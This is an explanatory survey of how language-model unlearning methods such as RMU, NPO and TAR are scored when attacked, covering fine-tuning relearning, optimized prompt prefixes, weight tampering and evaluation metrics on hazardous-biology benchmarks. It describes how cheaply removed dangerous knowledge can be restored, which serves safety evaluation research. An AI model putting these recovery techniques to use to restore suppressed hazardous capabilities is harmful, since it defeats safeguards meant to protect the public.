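# How language model unlearning methods rank when they are attacked

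## What are unlearning methods, and what does an attack on one look like?

Machine unlearning means changing a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never seen some of its training data. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) traces the interest in it to data-protection law. Most early methods erased single records or facts. With large language models, the targets grew to include copyrighted books and whole areas of hazardous knowledge, such as the parts of virology that would help someone make a weapon. Developers can hardly keep all such text out of a training corpus of trillions of words, so unlearning methods try to remove the knowledge afterwards, usually by briefly training the finished model further.

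A model can stop showing knowledge without losing it. Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024) showed this in *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, using Zephyr-7B, an open chat model with seven billion parameters. They tested it on WMDP-Bio, a set of four-option questions about dangerous biology on which random guessing scores 25%. The original model scored 64.4%. After RMU, a widely used unlearning method, it scored 29.9%, while its score on MMLU, a broad exam of general knowledge, fell only from 58.1% to 57.1%. Judged by these benign scores, meaning scores on ordinary questions with no attack, the unlearning had worked. The researchers then fine-tuned the unlearned model on five abstracts from the biology papers that define the dangerous topic. They went through the abstracts three times, one at a time, making fifteen small updates to the weights in total, and the WMDP-Bio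 score rose to 62.4%.

Five abstracts cannot contain the answers to 1,273 exam questions, so most of the answers must already have been in the weights. A second run is stronger evidence of this, because it brought the score to 61.6% with ten harmless general biology texts that exclude the dangerous material by design.

Łucki and colleagues ran the five-text attack on two more models, one unlearned with NPO and one trained to refuse with DPO, a standard safety-training method. Before the attack, all three models scored within two points of each other on ordinary questions, with DPO marginally best at 27.9% and NPO at 29.5%, so an evaluator who stopped there would have judged the methods about equally good. After the attack, DPO scored 57.3% and NPO scored 47.4%, fifteen points below RMU. The comparison is imperfect because the NPO model had already lost six points on MMLU, and its five texts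 were multiple-choice questions, while RMU's were plain abstracts.

### One objective, several losses

Fan, Wang and colleagues (2027), in *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope*, sort twelve unlearning methods into families and write the problem behind them as a single minimization:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \ell_f(\theta; D_f) + \lambda\,\ell_r(\theta; D_r)$$

Here $\theta$ is the model's weights. $D_f$ is the forget set, the data whose influence should be removed, and $D_r$ is the retain set, the data on which behaviour should stay the same. The forget loss $\ell_f$ falls as the model moves away from its old behaviour on the forget set. The retain loss $\ell_r$ falls as the model keeps its behaviour on the retain set. The coefficient $\lambda \geq 0$ sets the relative importance of the two losses. The methods differ mainly in what they use for $\ell_f$.

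Divergence-driven methods work on output probabilities. The simplest is GradDiff, short for gradient difference:

$$\ell_f = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\in D_f}\big[\log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big], \qquad \ell_r = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\in D_r}\big[\log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]$$

Here $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the probability the model gives to the text $y$ after the prompt $x$, and $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over the data set. The retain term is the ordinary training loss of a language model, and the forget term is the same loss with its sign flipped, so GradDiff makes the model worse at predicting forget text while still training it on retain text. Because a log-probability has no lower bound, training can keep reducing it, and often does until the model can no longer write coherently.

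Negative preference optimization (NPO) adds a brake:

$$\ell_f = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\in D_f}\left[-\frac{2}{\beta}\log\sigma\!\left(-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right)\right]$$

$\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the frozen original model, $\sigma$ is the logistic function $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$, and $\beta$ is a positive constant. To see the brake, write $r$ for the ratio $\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The expression in the brackets becomes $\frac{2}{\beta}\log(1+r^\beta)$, and its gradient is GradDiff's forget gradient multiplied by

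$$\frac{2r^\beta}{1+r^\beta}.$$

At the start the two models agree, so $r=1$ and the factor is 1. As the unlearned model gives the forget text less probability, $r$ and the factor fall towards zero, so examples the model has already suppressed have little further effect on the weights. With a very small $\beta$, the factor stays near 1 for longer and NPO reduces to plain gradient ascent. Even with this factor, models quickly collapsed when Łucki and colleagues applied NPO without a retain loss to a topic as broad as WMDP's. A later variant, SimNPO, drops the comparison with the original model and divides the log-probability by the length of the answer.

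Representation-level methods leave the output probabilities alone and disrupt the activations, the vectors of numbers that pass from one layer of the network to the next. In RMU, representation misdirection for unlearning, the losses are

$$\ell_f = \mathbb{E}_{x\in D_f}\big[\lVert M_\theta(x) - c\,\mathbf{u}\rVert_2^2\big], \qquad \ell_r = \mathbb{E}_{x\in D_r}\big[\lVert M_\theta(x) - M_{\text{ref}}(x)\rVert_2^2\big]$$

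where $M_\theta(x)$ is the activation of the model at a chosen layer, $M_{\text{ref}}(x)$ is the original model's activation there, $\mathbf{u}$ is a random vector fixed in advance, and $c$ sets how large the target is. On forget text, RMU drags the activation towards meaningless noise, and the layers above have little to work with. Łucki and colleagues describe the result as something like a switch. Once a hazardous concept appears in the prompt, the activations of all later tokens (the word fragments a model reads) come out distorted, and the model produces gibberish. RR, representation rerouting, penalizes cosine similarity to the original activation, so that the new activation ends up at right angles to the old one instead of at a fixed noise vector.

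(The naming is slightly messy. Li and colleagues present their method as CUT and steer activations along the difference between a "novice" prompt and an "expert" prompt, with no random vector. *Exploration Hacking* (2026) treats CUT and RMU as two names for one method, and the random-vector form is the one that evaluators attack.)

Rejection-based methods give the model something to say instead. The basic loss, which goes by the name IDK for "I don't know", is

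$$\ell_f = \mathbb{E}_{x\in D_f,\;y\in D_{\text{IDK}}}\big[-\log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]$$

with $D_{\text{IDK}}$ a stock of refusals. This is ordinary training on question-and-answer pairs in which every answer declines, and it makes a refusal the likeliest reply to a forget question. DPO, direct preference optimization, trains on pairs instead, raising the probability of a refusal relative to that of the correct answer. NPO is what remains of DPO when one deletes the preferred half of each pair, which is why the two formulas look alike although NPO never shows the model a refusal. IDK+AP adds an answer-preservation term that favours normal answers on retain questions. ELM, erasing via language modeling, trains the model to match what the original model would write if a prompt told it to answer as a novice.

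Some methods train the model on one of these losses while simulating an attack or deliberately disturbing the weights. The main attack-trained methods are NPO+SAM, RMU+LAT and TAR.

None of these formulas measures whether the information is still in the weights. GradDiff, NPO and the refusal losses depend only on output probabilities, while RMU and RR depend only on activations on the forget text. Training can satisfy the formula either by deleting the knowledge or by preventing the model from using it to answer, which may well be the smaller change.

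### The model that never saw the data

The agreed ideal for unlearning is a model that nobody could tell apart from one trained from scratch on the original data without the forget set. Retraining a large language model takes about as much compute as training it the first time, so for hazardous knowledge the retrained model is mostly hypothetical. The standard used in practice is narrower and covers only outputs. The unlearned model should answer the way a model trained without the data would.

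Łucki and colleagues argue that matching outputs is too weak a test for language models, citing ECO (embedding-corrupted prompts) as an example. ECO puts a small classifier in front of an unmodified model. When the classifier detects a forbidden topic, ECO adds noise to the prompt's embeddings, the vectors that represent its words, before they reach the model. ECO gets better WMDP results than RMU, and on ordinary questions it may look just like a model that was never trained on the papers. But the main model's weights are unchanged, so anyone who gets a prompt past the classifier gets the original model's answer.

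A model that was never trained on the material should score about 25% on WMDP-Bio, perhaps somewhat more where general biology helps it rule out options. A model that retains all of the material but has a scrambled readout also scores about 25%. No number of ordinary multiple-choice questions will distinguish the two, because both produce the same letters. Training each model for fifteen steps on five abstracts might, since the first would learn roughly what is in the abstracts, while the second would recover the ability to answer most of the test.

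Łucki and colleagues therefore define failure without reference to a retrained model. They count unlearning as failed if any method can recover substantial accuracy, either without updating the weights or by updating them on data that carry little or no information about the target knowledge. They limit the data this way because any model can learn virology from virology papers. They accept that fine-tuning on enough relevant text will bring removed knowledge back, a process called relearning, and they treat fast relearning as evidence that unlearning failed.

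### What the attacker can touch

In this literature, an attack is a test in which the evaluator picks a kind of access and a budget, tries to bring the knowledge back, and then measures forgetting again to get the post-attack score. *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper and colleagues, 2025) separates input-space attacks, which change only the prompt, from model tampering attacks, which change the weights or internal activations. It helps to divide tampering attacks further by whether the attacker has a copy of the model or only has access to one hosted by someone else.

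| Access | Where it occurs | What the attacker controls | Attack classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts only | Chat products, ordinary APIs | The text that goes in | Rephrasing, worked examples, optimized prefixes and suffixes |
| Fine-tuning access | A provider's fine-tuning service | The data for an extra round of training | Relearning, in-domain or out-of-domain |
| Full weights | Open releases, leaks | Everything | All of the above, plus reading or altering activations, pruning, quantization and weight noise |

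Relearning is in-domain if the fine-tuning data resemble the forget set and out-of-domain if they do not. This distinction matters most for a rented model, because the provider can screen uploads for dangerous papers but has no obvious reason to reject a page of Wikipedia. An attacker with the full weights can look for the answer in the middle of the network, for example by translating an intermediate layer's activations directly into words. The attacker can also alter the activations, for example by finding the direction along which the unlearned model differs from the original and subtracting it as the model runs. Quantization, which stores the weights with fewer bits, does not require an attacker, because people do it to fit a model onto a smaller computer.

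Greedy coordinate gradient (GCG) uses a model's gradients to search for a string of tokens that elicits an answer. The search requires access to the weights, so a customer with only a chat window could not run it. GCG still counts as an input-space attack because its output is text, which an attacker can build on one model and type into another, as Che and colleagues did in some of their tests.

An attack that needs more access to the model doesn't necessarily take more effort. In Che and colleagues' tests, building a GCG attack took between 5,120 and 25,600 forward passes through the model, while fine-tuning attacks ran for one to fifty training steps.

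Whether an attack is a fair test depends on what the method was designed to do. Li and colleagues designed theirs for closed models behind an API, and they concede that it does not prevent relearning in open ones. They do count malicious fine-tuning through an API as a danger, but in their scheme the provider unlearns after the customer has fine-tuned. In the five-abstract attack, the fine-tuning comes after the unlearning. The attack doesn't contradict their claims about open weights, but it undercuts the broader hope that an unlearned model lacks the knowledge, whoever has the weights.

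### The benchmarks

Most of the robustness results concern WMDP, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy. Li and colleagues had specialists write four-option questions on biology, cybersecurity and chemistry. Each question covers a precursor, a neighbour or a component of dangerous knowledge, so that publishing the test does not reveal the dangerous knowledge itself. To check that the proxy works, they tested models on 122 biology questions that they considered too sensitive to release. Models scored about the same on these as on the public questions, both before and after unlearning. Their paper reports 4,157 questions in all, whereas *Exploration Hacking* gives 3,668 for the public release. Scoring usually takes whichever of the letters A to D has the highest probability as the model's answer, which can expose knowledge in a model that would have refused to answer in words. For biology, the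 forget set consists of the research papers behind the questions, and the retain set is normally Wikitext, a collection of Wikipedia articles. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) still uses this pairing. Li and colleagues warn that a high score does not make a model dangerous, since it may lack the reasoning to combine the pieces. The same caution applies to a score that an attack has restored.

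TOFU and MUSE instead begin by fine-tuning a model on the target text, which is about invented authors in TOFU and comes from news or books in MUSE. They then test how well a method removes it. Because the fine-tuning is short, one can repeat it without the forget data to produce the ideal reference model for comparison. However, Fan and colleagues found that this first fine-tuning substantially reduced how well models follow instructions, before any unlearning had begun.

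The other half of a benign score measures how much general ability the model keeps after unlearning. The standard measure is MMLU, which has multiple-choice questions across 57 subjects, and AGIEval is a similar exam. MT-Bench grades multi-turn conversation, IFEval checks whether a model follows instructions, and GSM8K tests school math problems that need a written solution. Exams alone can miss a lot of damage. Che and colleagues trained a GradDiff model whose MMLU score fell from 0.64 to 0.52, while its MT-Bench score, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.78 to 0.13.

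## How is robustness scored, and what can distort the ranking?

Łucki and colleagues attacked RMU by fine-tuning the unlearned model on five abstracts. They could then compare the accuracy of the original model, the unlearned model and the fine-tuned model. Evaluators combine such accuracies in several ways, and the formula they choose can determine which method ranks first.

Let $O$ be the original model's score on the forget questions, $B_m$ the benign score after unlearning with method $m$, and $P_{m,a}$ the post-attack score after attack $a$. The robustness gap $G$ and the share of lost accuracy recovered $R$ are

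$$G_{m,a} = P_{m,a} - B_m, \qquad R_{m,a} = \frac{P_{m,a}-B_m}{O-B_m}.$$

$R$ is 0 if the attack restores none of the lost accuracy and 1 if it restores all of it. RMU's gap under that attack is 32.5 points and its $R$ is 94%. In the same tests, NPO's gap is 17.9 points and its $R$ is 51%.

Now take two invented methods and an original model that scores 65%.

| | Benign score | Post-attack score | Gap | Share recovered |
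|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method A | 45% | 50% | 5 points | 25% |
| Method B | 26% | 40% | 14 points | 36% |

Method A scores better than Method B on the gap and on the share recovered, but an attacker still gets more out of Method A. A method that changed nothing would have a perfect gap of zero. The post-attack score is better for ranking because it measures what the attacker ends up with, while the gap measures how far off the benign score was.

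*RepSelect* (Sondej, Yang and Mahdi, 2026) measures forgetting by the average probability per token that a model gives to the correct answer, which was 16.0% for the original model. Fine-tuning raised this probability from 13.7% to 14.8% for NPO, and from 2.0% to 3.8% for the paper's own method, RepSelect. The rise was smaller for NPO only because it had removed so little.

In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, Deeb and Roger (2024) use a "recovery rate" that is easy to confuse with $R$. It divides the unlearned model's accuracy after the attack by the original model's accuracy after the same attack. If the original scores 80% after the attack and the unlearned model rises from 30% to 70.4%, the recovery rate is 88%, but the unlearned model has closed only 81% of the gap between 30% and 80%. A model with nothing left to recover that guesses at 25% accuracy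 would still have a recovery rate of 31%.

It is a good idea to attack the original model too, because an attack can raise the score even of a model that has forgotten nothing. In Che and colleagues' tests, the best input-space attack raised the original model's WMDP-Bio score from 0.70 to 0.75.

With $K$ attacks, an evaluator can take the worst case $W_m$ or the average rank $\bar r_m$:

$$W_m = \max_a P_{m,a}, \qquad \bar r_m = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{a=1}^{K}\operatorname{rank}_a(m),$$

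where $\operatorname{rank}_a(m)$ is 1 for the method with the lowest score under attack $a$. These can disagree as well. If one method scores 30%, 30% and 64% under three attacks and its rival scores 35%, 35% and 40%, the first has the better average rank, and any attacker who can run the third attack gets nearly everything back. Average rank also depends on the list of attacks, so adding four variants of one prompt attack gives prompting four more votes. The worst case avoids both problems, but it is only as good as the strongest attack on the list.

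### Models too broken to attack

A model that has lost the ability to answer anything gets an excellent score on every formula above, because it performs at chance before the attack and probably afterwards too. TAR is the standard example. In Che and colleagues' tests, it resisted attacks strongly but severely damaged the model's fluency.

The simplest remedy is a utility threshold. In their main results, Deeb and Roger include only unlearning runs that lose at most 5% of the original accuracy on retain questions, and they repeat the comparison with thresholds of 10%, 30% and 100%. With this approach, a model just within the threshold counts as undamaged, and any damage that the chosen test can't detect is missed.

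Che and colleagues subtract the damage instead. Their unlearning score for a model $M'$ made from an original $M$ is

$$S(M') = \frac{[\,w(M)-w(M')\,]-[\,u(M)-u(M')\,]}{w(M)-w(\text{random})},$$

where $w$ is WMDP-Bio accuracy and $u$ is a weighted average of MMLU, AGIEval and MT-Bench, with half the weight on MT-Bench because it measures fluency. For RMU, WMDP-Bio fell by 0.44 and utility by 0.06, which gives $0.38/0.45 = 0.84$. The formula contains no attack. Che and colleagues used it to choose one checkpoint out of eight for each method, and their main table compares those. A method's most robust checkpoint may well have been a different one.

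Sondej and colleagues fix the damage in advance. They measure the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the original and the unlearned model on 128 held-out WikiText passages:

$$\mathrm{KL}(p_{\theta_0}\,\|\,p_\theta)=\mathbb{E}_x\sum_v p_{\theta_0}(v\mid x)\log\frac{p_{\theta_0}(v\mid x)}{p_\theta(v\mid x)}$$

Here $x$ is the text so far and $v$ runs over the possible next tokens. The KL divergence is zero when the two models make identical predictions. Training stops once the divergence exceeds 0.01, and the attack starts from the last checkpoint within that limit. The researchers prefer KL to the ordinary loss on retain text because KL is less noisy and rises almost steadily during unlearning.

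A fixed disruption budget puts all methods on the same footing, at least as far as predicting Wikipedia goes. But 0.01 is tight. NPO had barely begun to forget at that point, so its high post-attack score mostly reflects unlearning that never happened. Sondej and colleagues therefore also tried budgets from 0.003 to 0.3. Every one of the five standard methods they compared still had a post-attack answer probability above 11%, against 16.8% for the original model after the same attack. (They kept the settings that had worked best at 0.01, so the looser budgets may undersell those methods somewhat.)

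Dahlgren and Muhamed (2026), in *TamperTest*, follow the model through the whole attack. They fine-tune each model for 500 steps, test it every 100 steps, and compute a tamper resistance integral (TRI):

$$\mathrm{TRI}=\int_0^T \text{Safety}(t)\cdot\text{Capability}(t)\,dt$$

Safety is one minus WMDP-Bio accuracy. Capability is mean accuracy on MMLU, TruthfulQA (questions that invite common misconceptions) and ARC (school science). A model that resists the attack for 400 steps gets a higher TRI than one that fails at step 50, even if both end with the same scores. TRI multiplies safety by capability at each step before integrating, so a model must be both safe and capable at the same time to score well. Multiplying two separate areas would give credit for being capable early and safe late. The published values are all below 1, so they must be averages over the run.

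Oddly, the top two of the eleven models ranked, Phi-3-mini at 0.358 and Qwen3 1.7B at 0.334, have no tamper defence. Dahlgren and Muhamed suggest that Phi-3's synthetic training data may explain its place. That would make sense, because the formula can't distinguish a model that resists relearning from one that never learned much dangerous biology. TRI is therefore useful only for comparing methods applied to the same starting model.

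Small differences in score mean little. Llama 3 8B with latent adversarial training scored 0.321 and an undefended Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.316, a gap of 0.005, while halving the attack's batch size moved the undefended model's score by 0.022. The RR model, which scored 0.297, may not be a fair test of unlearning, because Che and colleagues list the RR checkpoint in the sample configuration among models trained to refuse jailbreaks, not among those that unlearned biology.

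TAR came last, at 0.145 in the table and 0.161 in the text, so multiplying by capability worked as intended. But its average safety was 0.917, which implies a WMDP-Bio accuracy of about 8%, compared with 25% for guessing. Presumably the model often failed to name any option, and the formula counted that as extra safety. Capping safety at 0.75, the score for guessing, would fix this.

### Did the attack recover the answer or teach it?

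Fine-tuning can teach a model new facts as well as recover facts it still holds. If the attacker's fine-tuning texts contain the test answers, a high score after the attack is not evidence that the model still had the knowledge after unlearning.

Under Deeb and Roger's strict definition, unlearning removes a fact only if nobody could infer anything about the answer from the unlearned weights. For example, if unlearning has removed the fact that the World Health Organization was founded in 1948, the weights should look no different from those of a model whose training data had said 1949. Formally, let $Y$ be the answer, treated as a random variable, $\theta$ the trained weights and $U$ the unlearning procedure. The mutual information $I(U(\theta);Y)$ must then be zero.

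Nobody can compute this for a large language model, so they approximate it with an attack. They collect facts that do not help anyone guess one another and split them at random into a set $T$ for the attacker and a set $V$ for the test. The developer unlearns both sets. The attacker fine-tunes on $T$, and the evaluator measures accuracy only on $V$. The best unlearning method is then the one that solves

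$$\min_U\;\max_{\text{Attack}}\;\mathbb{E}_{(T,V)}\Big[\text{Accuracy}_V\big(\text{Attack}_T(U_{T\cup V}(\theta))\big)\Big].$$

Knowing when one battle took place doesn't reveal the year of an unrelated treaty, so any knowledge the model recovers on $V$ must have been in its weights. Because $T$ cannot leak the answers to $V$, the attacker can also use far more data than five abstracts. Deeb and Roger used 628 questions for $T$ and 157 for $V$.

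As a control, they also generated random names with random birth years, then took a model that had never seen any of them and fine-tuned it on $T$. Its best accuracy on $V$ was 31.2%, a little above chance. Any relearning test should include a run like this, because it shows how much a model can learn from the attack alone.

Splitting works for separate facts but not for a skill such as programming, where practice on some tasks helps with the rest. A low score on $V$ also doesn't prove that a method removed the facts, because it might have hidden each one in a different part of the network, so that uncovering $T$ would not uncover $V$.

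### The argument that existing tests are inconclusive

Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* that many published attacks teach the model new information, and that the results depend too heavily on the test's format.

Feng and colleagues began with TOFU, writing ten multiple-choice questions about each of its 200 invented authors. They fine-tuned Phi-1.5, a small model released before TOFU existed, on 100, 200 or 500 of the questions and tested it on others. Accuracy on the held-out questions rose significantly, although Phi-1.5 had no knowledge of these authors to recover. They attribute the rise to spurious correlations between the entries. That explanation requires the questions to be split by author, since a random split would put questions about the same author in both the training and test sets. Practice with multiple-choice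 questions may also explain part of the rise. In any of these cases, an evaluator who ran the same fine-tuning on an unlearned model would wrongly count the rise as recovered knowledge.

Their second target is the prompt attack that Łucki and colleagues ran with an enhanced version of GCG. That attack optimized a 100-token prefix on fewer than ten questions and reached about 55% on WMDP-Bio. Feng and colleagues compare two quantities of information. Specifying the right option for 55% of roughly 1,300 four-option questions takes

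$$1300\times\log_2 4\times 0.55\approx 1430\ \text{bits},$$

while 100 tokens from a vocabulary of about 32,000 can hold

$$100\times\log_2 32000\approx 1500\ \text{bits}.$$

So the prefix is long enough to contain the answers, but that doesn't mean it does. An optimizer given fewer than ten questions can get the answers to the other questions only from the model it is attacking, and if the model still contains them, the unlearning has failed.

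To show that a prefix can raise scores by itself, Feng and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct on the WMDP-Bio test until it overfitted, then used seven questions to optimize a prefix against that model. Adding the prefix to the test questions raised the original model's accuracy from 39.9% to 53.8%. The prefix may have contained information about the answers, which the overfitted model had learned, or it may have made a small model better at multiple-choice questions. Optimizing a prefix against the original model would help to separate these explanations. The experiment does show that accuracy can rise by about 14 points when there is no unlearning to undo.

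I find the evidence on format harder to dismiss.

 

An evaluator can score a four-option question by the letter or by the text of the answer:

$$\hat\ell=\arg\max_{\ell\in\{A,B,C,D\}}\Pr(\ell\mid p), \qquad \hat a=\arg\max_{a\in\{a_1,\dots,a_4\}}\frac{1}{|a|}\log\Pr(a\mid q)$$

Here $p$ is the question with its lettered options, $q$ is the question alone, and $|a|$ is the length of an answer. After fine-tuning attacks, the unlearned models returned to near the original model's accuracy when scored by letter, but not when scored by text, particularly with NPO. With the enhanced GCG prefix, accuracy was 53.9% by letter and 26.3% when Feng and colleagues checked what the model wrote. That 26.3% is about chance if the model was choosing among four texts, but well above chance if it had to write the answer unaided, because guessing would then almost never succeed.

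Fan and colleagues find that multiple-choice accuracy often overstates the success of unlearning because it doesn't measure what the model generates. Feng and colleagues' results suggest that it can also overstate the success of an attack. This is a good reason to report scores for generated text alongside multiple-choice accuracy.

The format of the attacker's fine-tuning data also matters. Feng and colleagues took an NPO model unlearned on multiple-choice questions and an RMU model unlearned on plain papers, and fine-tuned each on retain data in both formats. The models tended to relearn from fewer samples when the format matched the one used for unlearning. An evaluator who attacks every method with the same texts may therefore give some methods an easier test.

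Feng and colleagues also compared RMU and NPO by searching for the shortest added string that makes a model produce the right answer. When the model only had to prefer the right letter over the other three, both methods reduced the attacker's success slightly. When the right letter had to beat every other token in the vocabulary, both reduced it a lot. When the model had to write out the answer, RMU reduced the attacker's success, but NPO raised it above the original model's. An evaluator's conclusion about NPO could therefore depend on which test they used.

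They recommend that evaluators state an "injection budget", a limit on how much information an attack may add, and report leakage across several formats. They tested only a few methods on academic benchmarks, and present the results as proof that the flaws exist. The results don't show that most reported recoveries are false. Splitting the facts as Deeb and Roger do, with a no-knowledge control, addresses much of the concern that an attack teaches the model new information, but not the concern that leakage depends on the format.

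### How hard did the attacker try?

A method can look robust because the attack was weak. The fine-tuning attacks behind Che and colleagues' main results used at most 16 steps and 128 examples. Dahlgren and Muhamed ran 500 steps of eight examples each, and Deeb and Roger made six passes over their 628 questions. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) lists earlier studies by the largest number of steps they tried, but warns that models, data, batch sizes and other settings differ too much for more than a rough comparison. Post-attack scores from different papers therefore aren't directly comparable.

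More steps don't help if the learning rate is wrong. If it is too low, the model hardly changes, and if it is too high, the attack ruins the model. Deeb and Roger tried six learning rates, from $10^{-7}$ to $3.2\times10^{-6}$, and kept the one that recovered the most accuracy. They searched more widely against RepNoise, a method designed to make harmful fine-tuning difficult, and recovered as much accuracy as they got by fine-tuning the original model. RepNoise might have seemed robust if they had tried only a single default setting.

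Evaluators also have to decide when to stop the attack. Deeb and Roger report the best result from six epochs, and Sondej and colleagues the best from ten, since a real attacker would keep the most successful checkpoint. This is reasonable, but the highest of several noisy measurements tends to be an overestimate. Deeb and Roger's accuracies have an estimated uncertainty of up to 5.5 points, and this selection could explain part of the control's rise from 25% to 31.2%. Choosing the checkpoint on one set of questions and reporting accuracy on another would avoid the problem.

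The defender's tuning matters as much. Sondej and colleagues ran 30 trials for every method and chose the settings with the lowest score after the fine-tuning attack, while Che and colleagues chose checkpoints by their benign unlearning score. Tuning against the attack shows what a method can achieve when its developer knows the attack in advance, but it may overstate the method's robustness to an attack the developer did not foresee.

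An adaptive attack uses knowledge of the defence. Sondej and colleagues built attackers that confine their updates to the directions RepSelect edits, and these recovered less than plain fine-tuning did. One failed adaptive attack is weak evidence of safety, because a better one may exist, but there is even less evidence for a method tested only against generic attacks.

### Knowledge inserted for the test

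Knowledge that an evaluator inserts by fine-tuning, as in TOFU and MUSE, may be unusually easy to remove. Deeb and Roger found recovery rates of at least 88% for facts from pretraining. For random birthdays they had inserted, the rate was below 35% after unlearning with GradDiff or by training on wrong answers. Chance is 25%, so the attack brought back very little in these cases. RMU's recovery rate stayed high even on the birthdays, so inserted facts separated methods that had scored similarly on pretraining facts.

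Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning makes relatively superficial changes, which later training can easily reverse. Pretraining may also present a fact in many wordings and contexts, whereas a random birthday has no connection to anything else the model knows. Deeb and Roger tested only one inserted dataset, so they could not separate the effect of fine-tuning from that of using random facts. Because of their warning, Sondej and colleagues left out TOFU and MUSE and tested only on content that was already in the model.

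## Which methods lead in the broadest head-to-head comparisons?

The two broadest comparisons both start from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open chat model from Meta, and try to remove dangerous biology knowledge the model already had. Che and colleagues test eight unlearning methods against eleven kinds of attack, measuring forgetting only by multiple-choice accuracy. Fan and colleagues test twelve methods against fewer attacks, but they also examine what the attacked models write. Six methods appear in both studies, so their results can be checked against each other. A third large comparison, *OpenUnlearning* (2025), ranks SimNPO first of eight methods on ten metrics and notes limitations in its own ranking procedure. It deals mainly with TOFU's invented authors, so it is less relevant to hazardous knowledge.

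### Eight methods under eleven attacks

Che and colleagues trained each of the eight methods on 1,600 passages from the biology papers behind WMDP, used up to 1,600 Wikipedia passages as the retain set, and saved eight checkpoints per method. They also included a TAR model already released by its developers, for a total of 65 models. One of the methods, RepNoise, pushes the activations on harmful text towards random noise. Another, PB&J (short for "pullback and project"), learns projections of the activations that hurt performance on the forget set as much as possible while changing the outputs on ordinary text as little as possible.

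Five of the attacks are input-space attacks, which add a string to the question. GCG and AutoPrompt use gradients to find the string, while BEAST searches among strings to which the model assigns high probability. In PAIR, a second language model proposes a string and revises it based on how well it worked. The fifth attack uses a prefix that the researchers wrote by hand. Each string had to work for every question, and the researchers developed the strings on 64 WMDP-Bio questions set aside for this purpose. This prevents an optimizer from succeeding trivially by tailoring a string to each question, which can force out the right letter whether or not the model retains the relevant knowledge.

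The six tampering attacks perturb the prompt's embeddings, perturb the activations at the fifth layer, prune 15% of the weights, or fine-tune the model in one of three ways. Full fine-tuning changes all the weights, while LoRA (low-rank adaptation) trains a small set of added weights. Che and colleagues call the third kind benign because it uses LoRA on Wikipedia text alone. They also tried two other attacks, very long prompts full of worked examples and questions translated into other languages, but dropped both because they consistently failed.

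The table gives WMDP-Bio accuracy for each method's best checkpoint, with methods ordered by accuracy after the strongest tampering attack. The best checkpoint is the one with the highest unlearning score, which increases with forgetting, subtracts lost utility, and is ideally 1. MT-Bench, the conversation test, is scored from 0 to 1.

| Method | No attack | Best prompt attack | Best tampering attack | Unlearning score | MT-Bench |
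|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.00 | 0.78 |
| TAR | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.36 | 0.09 | 0.12 |
| RMU | 0.26 | 0.34 | 0.57 | 0.84 | 0.68 |
| RMU+LAT | 0.32 | 0.39 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.71 |
| PB&J | 0.31 | 0.32 | 0.64 | 0.85 | 0.78 |
| RepNoise | 0.29 | 0.30 | 0.65 | 0.78 | 0.71 |
| RR | 0.26 | 0.28 | 0.66 | 0.96 | 0.76 |
| GradDiff | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.67 | 0.17 | 0.13 |
| ELM | 0.24 | 0.38 | 0.71 | 0.95 | 0.76 |

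RR has the best unlearning score, and prompt attacks barely affect it, but tampering raises its accuracy to 0.66, which ranks it sixth of eight. Tampering affects ELM more. Before the attack, ELM has the lowest accuracy of all and an unlearning score 0.01 below RR's. After tampering, its accuracy is 0.71, the same as the original model's under the same kinds of attack, so as far as this test can show, the attacker recovers everything that was removed.

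TAR is far ahead of the rest at 0.36, but its MT-Bench score of 0.12 means it can hardly hold a conversation, which is why Che and colleagues call its robustness "unremarkable". Damage may not fully explain TAR's resistance, though, because GradDiff is about as damaged, with an MT-Bench score of 0.13, and still goes from 0.25 to 0.67 under attack.

Among the models that can still write, RMU leads with 0.57. The next five rows, counting GradDiff, lie between 0.64 and 0.67 and are too close to rank. On roughly 1,200 questions, an accuracy near 0.65 has a standard error of about 1.4 points, not counting variation between training runs. RMU's seven-point lead is probably real, but RMU still doesn't offer much protection, since the attack restored 31 of the 44 points of accuracy it had removed.

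Che and colleagues' training setup may have put three of the methods at a disadvantage. To stay close to the original papers, they applied GradDiff, ELM and RR through LoRA and the other five by changing the model's own weights. GradDiff, ELM and RR also had the highest scores after tampering. An edit confined to a small set of added weights may be easier to reverse. But RMU's edit was also small, changing only three of the model's layers, and Che and colleagues didn't train any method both ways, so the pattern could be a coincidence.

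### Sixteen steps, and one

Fine-tuning attacks undid the most unlearning. Che and colleagues used nine fine-tuning recipes, which differed in the text, the number of steps, the learning rate and whether they used LoRA. Some recipes trained on the hazardous papers themselves, others on WMDP's biology retain set, which consists of harmless papers, and one on Wikipedia. For every method that had preserved the model's utility, at least one recipe restored more than 30 points.

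The paper's main claim is that 16 steps are enough. According to its main text, all the runs used at most 16 steps and 128 examples, but the appendix lists four recipes with 400 examples and 25 or 50 steps, so some of the highest scores in the table may have taken more than 16 steps.

This doubt doesn't apply to the shortest attack, a single training step on 64 passages of harmless biology. It raised accuracy by more than 25 points for six of the eight methods, which is over 300 extra correct answers on a test of this size. As with the harmless texts in Łucki and colleagues' attack, the passages can't have taught the model that much, so this is the most convincing result in the study.

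TAR must be one of the two exceptions. According to the text, only one of the nine recipes raised its accuracy by more than ten points. (The table puts the largest rise at eight, so the two figures don't quite match.)

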